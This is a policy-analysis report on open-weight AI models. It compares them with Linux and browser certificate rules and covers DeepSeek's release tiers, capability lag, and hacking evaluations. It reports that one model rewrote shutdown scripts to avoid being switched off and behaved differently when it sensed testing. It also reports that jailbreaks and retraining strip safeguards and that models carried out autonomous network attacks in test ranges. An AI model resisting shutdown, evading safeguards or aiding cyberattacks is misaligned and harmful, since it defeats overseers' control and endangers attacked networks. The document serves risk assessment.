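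Other free or cheap issuers did poorly without the browsers' approval. CAcert, a volunteer group incorporated in 2003, also gave certificates away, but the major browsers never accepted it and it remained marginal. StartCom lost the approval it had. In an online discussion of Google's plans for Symantec, an angry site owner recalled that Google had removed StartCom for lying about its ties to another issuer, WoSign. The owner complained that the removal had broken all their websites and that the large American issuers cost more than ten times as much. StartCom's low price had won it loyal customers, but they could not keep it on the browsers' lists.

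### How much of the market it took

Let's Encrypt's share depends heavily on what is counted. The figures below up to 2019 come from Aas and colleagues, and the later ones come from W3Techs website surveys (2025, 2026).

| What the share measures | Date | Let's Encrypt's share |
|---|---|---|
| The million most popular websites | July 2016 | 2% |
| The million most popular websites | January 2019 | Over 25% |
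| Valid certificates in public logs | January 2019 | 57% |
| New secure connections by users of Firefox's test version | September 2019 | 3.7% |
| The 1,000 most popular websites whose issuer is known | October 2025 | 23.7% |
| All websites whose issuer is known | September 2026 | 67.5% |

Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, already dominated by number of certificates in 2019. Its share of actual traffic was still small because the busiest sites stayed with commercial issuers. Over 83 percent of the top 100 sites used certificates that also verified the identity of the company behind the site, which Let's Encrypt does not offer. Most Let's Encrypt users had never had a certificate before, but of the roughly 94,000 consistently popular sites that had moved to it by 2019, three quarters had previously used another issuer.

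The commercial issuers may have faced less pressure than the free issuer's growth suggests, which matters for the comparison with AI. Their list prices in 2019 were the same as in 2015 or higher, and not all of them have declined since. W3Techs' *Market share trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) recorded that DigiCert's share of websites fell from 3.7 to 1.9 percent between January 2025 and January 2026, while GlobalSign's rose from 22.0 to 24.1 percent. The case shows that the rules survived a free rival, but it is weaker evidence that they would have survived one that took most of the incumbents' income.

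The rules also became stricter after Let's Encrypt arrived. Its certificates last 90 days, while other issuers commonly sold them for a year or more. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, and automatic renewal makes them practical. In April 2025 the forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime for all issuers to 47 days by 2029. Issuers and websites that still handle certificates by hand will find that laborious, but the automatic renewal used by Let's Encrypt, the free entrant, made the stricter rule easier to adopt.

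Free certificates helped spread encryption more widely than the older issuers had. According to ISRG, the share of encrypted connections worldwide, measured through Firefox, rose from below 30 percent to about 80 percent in roughly five years, though Let's Encrypt was only one of the causes. An encrypted site can still be fraudulent. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, had certificates by 2019. Aas and colleagues argued that issuers cannot see enough of a site's content to police it. The rules require issuers to confirm who controls a site, which software can check in seconds. It is much harder to verify a developer's judgment of what a model could help a stranger do, which AI safety standards require.

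### The removal of Symantec

Accepting a newcomer that complies is an easy test of a standard. Browser makers faced a harder test in 2017, when one of the world's largest certificate issuers had broken the rules.

In January of that year, a post on a public mailing list reported suspicious certificates from Symantec. The company first identified 127. By March, Google's Chrome team, which was investigating, had counted at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Google said anyone could easily have spotted the problems from public information and what Symantec had shared. Google based its case on the broken procedures and did not need to prove that criminals had used any of the certificates.

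Symantec had issued too many certificates for browsers to stop trusting them all at once. In January 2015 it had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates, and in early 2017 its certificates accounted for 42 percent of those that Firefox checked. Google thought the second figure greatly overstated the likely disruption, because it gave extra weight to busy sites that renewed automatically. An immediate ban would still have broken many websites, and their visitors would have learned to click through security warnings. Google was also wary of acting alone, since users who see an error in only one browser tend to blame the browser.

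Google therefore proposed to shorten the accepted life of Symantec's certificates in stages. After months of public argument, the browser makers settled on a different plan, under which independent companies would issue certificates for Symantec while it rebuilt its systems. Medin (2017), in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal*, reported that Symantec had been working on this since 1 June. The first cut-off in Google's final plan was April 2018, much later than the August 2017 date it had originally proposed.

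Symantec objected publicly, then gave in and sold the business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it, as *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) recounts. Under the schedule in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), DigiCert would take over issuing certificates by 1 December 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October. A few separately run and audited issuers were exempt.

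The other browser makers took part, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a cross-browser consensus. In the first stage, Firefox began rejecting the older certificates in May 2018, which affected fewer than 0.15 percent of websites, according to SecurityWeek (2018). In September, Microsoft (2018) began withdrawing its trust, citing compliance problems.

Mozilla had planned to reject all Symantec certificates on 23 October 2018, but well over 1 percent of the million most popular sites were still using them, according to The Media Trust's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't*. Mozilla decided that waiting was better for its users overall, even though the delay carried its own risk and DigiCert was offering free replacements. Google went ahead, and Firefox followed with version 64 that December, almost two years after the first public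 complaint.

So the gatekeepers did enforce the rules against a very large member, although the process was slow and burdened them somewhat. It helped that outsiders could find the evidence, that a few browser makers controlled access to nearly all users, and that each affected site could get a new certificate elsewhere. Let's Encrypt probably made switching easier by offering a free replacement to sites that needed only a basic certificate. A free rival can strengthen enforcement in this way if it obeys the rules itself.

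### What goes with survival

POSIX lasted because companies profited from following it. The certificate rules lasted even though following them cost money, because browsers could reject certificates from an issuer that broke them. The Linux Standard Base offered no such profit and carried no such penalty. Symbian was a shared product, and its members could earn more by using a different one.

Premise 2 is therefore wrong as it stands, because a free rival can follow the same safety standard as everyone else. But the premise does reflect a real weakness: members of a voluntary safety standard can leave when it suits them, as Monterey's partners could, unless someone can impose a serious penalty for leaving. A safety standard needs such a gatekeeper more than POSIX did, because following it brings less direct benefit.

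AI has no obvious equivalent of the browser. A certificate is useless unless other people's browsers accept it, while a downloaded model works on its owner's computer whether or not anyone approves of it. Cloud and chip companies might act as gatekeepers for some uses, and regulators for others, but each controls only part of the route between a model and its users. That is a serious limitation when the danger comes from the least protected model. Browsers largely avoid this problem by refusing every issuer that is not on their lists.

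A gatekeeper also needs reasons to act. Browser makers had them, since people who lose money on a fake banking site may blame the browser, and most of the income from certificates went to other companies. A cloud provider would find it harder to refuse an open-weight model that it earns money from running.

These four cases cannot show how often standards survive free rivals, because they were picked to illustrate a distinction and differ in too many ways, including industry, decade and the burden of the duties involved. The evidence that gatekeepers matter comes mainly from the certificate case, though the contrast within it between Let's Encrypt, StartCom and CAcert strengthens the point. In that case, automation had made compliance unusually easy, and a browser maker had backed Let's Encrypt from the start. None of the four cases combines burdensome duties, a capable free rival and no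 gatekeeper. AI developers could face that combination, and the closest precedent is the Linux Standard Base, which faded even without a rival.

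## Who builds open-weight models and who can withhold them

A company that relies on an open-weight model can lose access to new versions, because one developer usually trains the model and decides whether to publish the next one. No single supplier could have withheld new versions of Linux from IBM. This difference bears on the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that open-weight models resemble Linux in the ways that mattered, because Linux hurt Monterey by improving while Itanium was late. If Linux development had stopped in 1999, IBM could still have used the existing copies for free, but it would have needed something else for its larger servers.

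### How Linux stays free

Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 and soon placed it under the GNU General Public License. Anyone may distribute or sell a changed version, but they must offer recipients its source code under the same licence. A company that alters Linux only for its own servers can keep the changes private. Many companies submit their changes anyway, because otherwise they would have to redo them for each new version.

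Most changes to Linux are small enough for another programmer to read line by line. The person in charge of the part of the system being changed reviews the change and passes it up to Torvalds, who publishes a new version about every two months. Employers pay for most of this work. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, counted about 15,600 contributors from more than 1,400 companies between 2005 and 2017, and attributed only about 8 percent of recent changes to people it knew to be unpaid. Each employer pays for its own engineers and gets everyone else's work in return.

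Contributors also keep the copyright in what they write, so nobody can change the licence without the consent of thousands of people. If a company withdraws its engineers, the other contributors still have all the code and can keep developing it. SCO demanded licence fees from Linux users while it was suing IBM, and Linux development continued throughout.

### What users can do with weights

| Question | Linux | Leading open-weight models |
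|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Programmers at many companies, some of them competitors | Mostly the staff of one company per model |
| Who pays? | Each employer pays for its own contribution | The developer pays for the training run before release |
| Can users improve the common version? | Yes, by submitting changes | Rarely; they mostly alter their own copies |
| Who can stop new versions? | Nobody | The developer |

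The third row follows from how training works. It adjusts billions of weights together, and no reviewer can read the changes and judge what they will do. Two users who improve the same model in different ways end up with two models. Averaging the two models' weights sometimes keeps both improvements and sometimes damages both. The next official version usually comes from a new training run by the developer, which may use none of the users' work.

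Users could take over more of the development if developers released the training data and code, which they usually withhold. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI.

The licences also differ. NVIDIA lists the MIT licence for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in August 2026. That licence lets anyone modify the model and keep the modified version private, and it does not require DeepSeek to publish a successor.

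Software companies have closed their products as well. In 2023 HashiCorp put restrictive terms on Terraform, a widely used tool for managing servers, and within weeks a group of other companies copied the last open-source version and continued it as OpenTofu. Users of an abandoned open-weight model could copy it just as easily. But to produce a much stronger successor, they would have to pay for a large training run and find people who could run it.

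### Who publishes and who has stopped

The leading publishers of open-weight models are individual companies, most of them Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), a June assessment of the risks to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had already concluded that Chinese models, especially the open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts.

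These companies learn from one another. Many Chinese developers first built on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI, and DeepSeek's technical reports have described methods that others could copy. This shared progress depends on each company continuing to publish.

A developer's policy on releasing weights can change quickly. Meta released the Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025, but a year later it launched Muse Spark, the first model in its next line, as a closed model. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, closed, but was still publishing the weights of smaller Qwen models in December 2026. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed the following year, and returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models less capable than its best.

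A developer can also withhold part of a model or delay its release. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the danger of misuse. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

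### The nearest thing to a commons

Some models come much closer to Linux. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training, so other groups can repeat the training or restart it partway through. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and its reasoning variant performed nearly as well as an Alibaba model of the same size. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

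A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A public institution therefore paid for a larger training run than DeepSeek's, but produced a weaker model. A commons would need the companies' engineering skill as well as money for compute, and it would need both again for every new generation of models.

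Both projects differ from Linux, which is built as a commons, because one organisation or a small consortium designs each model and the licences let others keep their improved versions private.

Training over the internet spreads the work more widely. The processors in a data centre normally exchange results at every step, but ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. When the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, each site trained its own copy of the model for about 100 steps before the sites compressed and averaged their changes. Up to 14 sites on three continents took part at once, each with eight data-centre processors. The model had 10 billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 models from the year before.

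Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, was the largest such run at the time. The model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and participants could join or leave the run without approval. The developers found it competitive with models trained conventionally with similar amounts of compute, including the largest Llama 2 model. By the same estimate, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh as many as that of DeepSeek-V3, which was more than a year older.

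So the method works, but the volunteers mostly contribute processing power, while a small team chooses the data and the design. These projects also still depend on companies. Prime Intellect started its later models, INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, from models by Alibaba and Z.AI respectively, and trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster. If companies stopped publishing models, such projects would lose their best starting points.

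### DeepSeek's rule for withholding a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy stating when it would not release a model's weights. The company wrote that it remained committed to open weights and did not regard openness itself as the risk. 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, though readers had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy or only taken down the file.

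The 12-page summary deals with four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, mainly a model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people or influential decision-makers.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, lists self-replication, deception and seeking power among the behaviours this covers.

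In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. On the second question, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is inclined to. DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and its paid service for developers. Before publishing weights, it must test the model without the filters that run only on its own servers.

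DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models worldwide. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company compares them separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
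|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against its red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Do the red-line analysis, document a sufficient safety margin and get committee approval |

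A model can be in L1 for chemistry and L3 for cyberattacks, and a single L3 result blocks publication unless DeepSeek can document the margin. For L2 models, the company is to favour safeguards that still work after release, according to the fullest press account of the policy, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reported that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

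The DeepSeek committee that approves releases has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists their teams, which include management, security, legal, product and operations. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but does not have to. It keeps the record of the safety margin internal, but promises to publish a summary of the test results and the reasons for the release with each model. Outsiders could judge whether those reasons were plausible, but could not easily check how wide the margin was.

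The red lines come from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published in July 2026. A red line is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. Assessors judge how close a model is to a red line by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it or what might go wrong, and what it makes possible. The laboratory had already tested models with the framework's first version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated that work in February.

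Much of the framework assumes that a developer can still restrict users or withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues adapt it to open weights in the companion guide. They recommend stricter thresholds than for closed models, because an open release reaches every kind of user at once and a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the result. They also consider how well society can defend itself. For instance, the same help with biology is more dangerous where companies that sell synthetic DNA do not check what customers order.

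Their guide also recommends that the developer retrain the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would, and measure what it can then do. This is a harder test than removing the server's filters, which leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe testing without filters but don't mention retraining.

### How one model would be classed

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 came out before the policy, but an outside evaluation shows roughly how it would have fared. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the model with GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered the policy's four areas, with separate tests for biology and chemistry. DeepSeek commissioned the study but could not change or veto the findings.

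Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five tests. That would put it in L1 on all five, so DeepSeek could publish the weights after its ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

The same study found weaknesses that the tier would not reflect. Without added filters, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with the filters on. The 40 percent figure is the relevant one for downloaded copies. Both figures need some caution because the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. When testers adapted their attacks to get past the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The L1 tier itself would not prompt a closer look, but DeepSeek could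 still hold back an L1 model over such results because its policy rules out any release with unacceptable remaining risk.

The choice of tests could also change the tier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier DeepSeek V4 did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested on several tests the report did not include, including one on cyberattacks. Companies usually want their models to look strong, but under this policy a weak result in a dangerous area makes publication easier, so DeepSeek would have less reason to look for the tests on which its model did best.

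### A test that moves with the competition

Because the tiers are relative, a model can move down a tier without becoming safer. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some measure of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Progress by closed developers also raises the boundary between L2 and L3. A model that scores 82 starts in L3 but would drop to L2 once the best closed model reached 90.

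There is a reasonable case for the lower boundary, since withholding a model protects few people if they can already download a stronger one. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with what is already available. The upper boundary is harder to defend on those grounds, because a closed model with working safeguards gives attackers less freedom than one they can download.

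Relative tests also miss gradual change. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each adds little to the one before. DeepSeek's assessments are supposed to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, and its red lines are meant to stay fixed when competitors advance. But the red-line analysis begins only at L2. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI avoids the problem of gradual change by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

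If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, L1 releases could never raise the lower boundary, because each would be weaker than a model already available. The boundary would rise only when somebody approved a release in L2 or L3. But a developer with no such policy can also raise the boundary, which would make the test easier for the companies that have one.

### Whether one willing developer is enough

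An obvious reply is that this care comes too late. Nobody can recall published weights, and if six developers hold back their next models, a seventh can still release one.

The reply is largely right about misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, and a copy saved today will still work in five years. Developers who later withhold their models can keep more dangerous abilities from being released, but they can't withdraw those already available.

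It is less convincing about commercial pressure on closed developers. A model from 2026 will lose most of its appeal to paying customers as closed models improve, so the pressure lasts only if somebody keeps paying for new training runs and releasing the weights. Hundreds of companies shared the cost of developing Linux, whereas an open-weight developer pays for its training runs alone and can decide to withhold its next model, as Meta did.

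A few companies closing their models need not end the supply of open-weight models, since one remaining developer could continue it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are seven developers and each independently has a 70 percent chance of closing its next leading model. The chance that at least one stays open is then about 92 percent. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of closing, that figure would be about 52 percent.

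The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. Most of them work in China and compete for similar customers. A new Chinese rule, a shortage of chips or a serious attack with an open-weight model could lead several of them to stop releasing weights at once. DeepSeek and Z.AI already draw on the same risk framework. The last developer still releasing weights might also be a weak one, whose free model would put little pressure on anyone.

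The supply of strong open-weight models is therefore easier to interrupt than the supply of Linux ever was, which weakens premise 3. But so far the developers have not all stopped releasing open weights at the same time, and DeepSeek's policy would still have let it publish its August model. A closed developer planning its next release has to assume that free competing models will keep appearing.

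## How closely open-weight models substitute for closed ones

Free open-weight models put pressure on closed developers only if people can use them for the same work. Customers and attackers judge this differently, so a model can be a good enough substitute for one group but not the other.

### Good enough to buy, capable enough to harm

An open-weight model is commercially mature for a task when most customers would accept its work at its price. Such a model threatens closed developers' revenue, as Linux threatened Santa Cruz's. A model is dangerously mature when it crosses a threshold such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack. This can undermine safeguards on closed models, because a filter does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable model without one.

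An open-weight model can become useful to attackers before or after it becomes useful to businesses. A business needs software that works nearly every time, while an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent, and failures may alert the victim, but a model too unreliable to sell could still be useful to a criminal. A model can also become useful to businesses first, because most of what customers pay for is harmless. For example, it can fix routine software faults without knowing enough biology to help anyone build a weapon.

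### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on a given kind of task. To measure it, an evaluator scores an open-weight model and looks back for the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high:

lag today = today's date − first date on which a closed model reached the open-weight model's score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on release day makes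 open models look closer than one made a month later does.

The method can also measure a lag only after open-weight models have caught up. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the same index, and nobody can yet measure how long open-weight models will take to reach that score.

Other evaluators have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both estimate how far open-weight models lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test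 of visual reasoning that uses photos of furniture assembly.

| Evaluator | Kind of task | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
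| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

The table can't show a trend because each row uses different tests. AISI's own results are more useful for tracking change over time. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

Extending such a trend is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a straight line to scores on a popular general index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. The length of task that open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for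 closed models, and at those rates the lag would disappear in about eleven months.

These estimates mostly compare models that the public can use, and developers have stronger models than the ones they release. Anthropic already had its latest model when it announced the six-week delay in November. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers in October, before publishing the weights. Open-weight models therefore trail the best models in existence by more than the published figures suggest. Customers can ignore the extra lag, since they can't buy an unreleased model. It matters more for safety, because a developer can learn what its unreleased model can do and warn others before a free equivalent appears.

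### Why the lag depends on the task

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US testing centre CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its percentage scores with those of several closed models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
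| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (published tasks) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test couldn't reveal a lag if there were one. The gap is much wider on the unpublished programming tasks than on the published ones. This may be because developers train their models on material that resembles well-known tests, or because the unpublished tasks are harder. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished tasks. A customer who relied on published scores would probably overestimate how well the free model could replace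 the closed one.

A small gap on short questions can also become a large one over a day's work, because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 32 steps and any failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes about 52 percent of such jobs, while one with 95 percent accuracy finishes about 19 percent.

Coding may be a partial exception. The newsletter Interconnects expected open-weight models to stay close there, since public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works.

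Evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than in general ability, where it matched one from December 2025. Epoch AI's two indexes show a longer lag in hacking.

### What the hacking tests involved

AISI based its July estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, while the eight hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched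 a closed model five months older.

The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI reported results from one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer ranges than short tasks, and it couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

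The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at its developer's listed prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test. UK AISI and CAISI examined it together in July, before its weights were public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best closed models but better than GLM-5.2.

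| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained full control of the target program | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

The middle row shows the difference between the two kinds of maturity. Few businesses would pay for a tool that finished the job once in ten attempts, but the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected companies.

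By the end of the year, open-weight models had caught up with the spring's advances. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's newer model matched a leading closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. Open-weight models had become considerably more dangerous, even though AISI judged that their lag behind closed models had "broadly held".

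### How well the free models' safeguards worked

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, even when testers added a published trick for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten attack-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose, and an attacker has little reason to state one. SaferAI's tasks may have resembled this second set, which would explain why its results differed from CAISI's. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, although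 CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was stronger at hacking. Z.ai's staged release included a two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past those protections in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed in their tests of Claude models with safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers see free models as unsafe. But the joint institutes had a similar result with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the institutes set.

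### Whether developers can build safeguards that last

The only safeguards that come with a model's downloaded weights are the refusals its developer trained into it. A model can behave much worse without the provider's filters, as Concordia AI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Trained refusals are easy to remove because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge largely intact. A user can retrain the model or edit its weights directly until it stops refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured what models could do with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference grew with model size. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, others can use the altered copy. CFG, a European think tank, noted that thousands of such models were already available on Hugging Face, so a user needs no technical skill beyond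 finding one.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by imitating the attacker during training. They repeatedly retrain a copy of the model for harmful purposes and adjust the original so that such retraining works less well. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that these safeguards survived hundreds of rounds of retraining. Qi and colleagues then showed that small changes to how the attacker retrained the model could defeat them.

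Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI filtered out documents related to biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models kept their other abilities and resisted 10,000 rounds of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a well-funded attacker could retrain for longer. Hacking would be harder to filter out than biology, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, and many customers pay for models that can do that work.

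Companies also publish separate screening tools, such as Shieldstral from the French developer Mistral, which checks text and images against written rules. It helps a business that wants to run an open-weight model responsibly, but an attacker can leave it out. AISI thought that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### What defenders gain

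Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines to look for security weaknesses without sending patient records or private code to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model while it is in use. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thought this was overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal group can.

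Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI needed only a download to test GLM-5.2. To test the hacking ability of American models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to weights. Open weights make independent checks much easier to arrange, though they do not show what data the developer used. To keep such benefits, Özcan and colleagues proposed tiered release, in which a developer opens a model in stages according to its risk, together with spending on safeguards and on society's preparedness.

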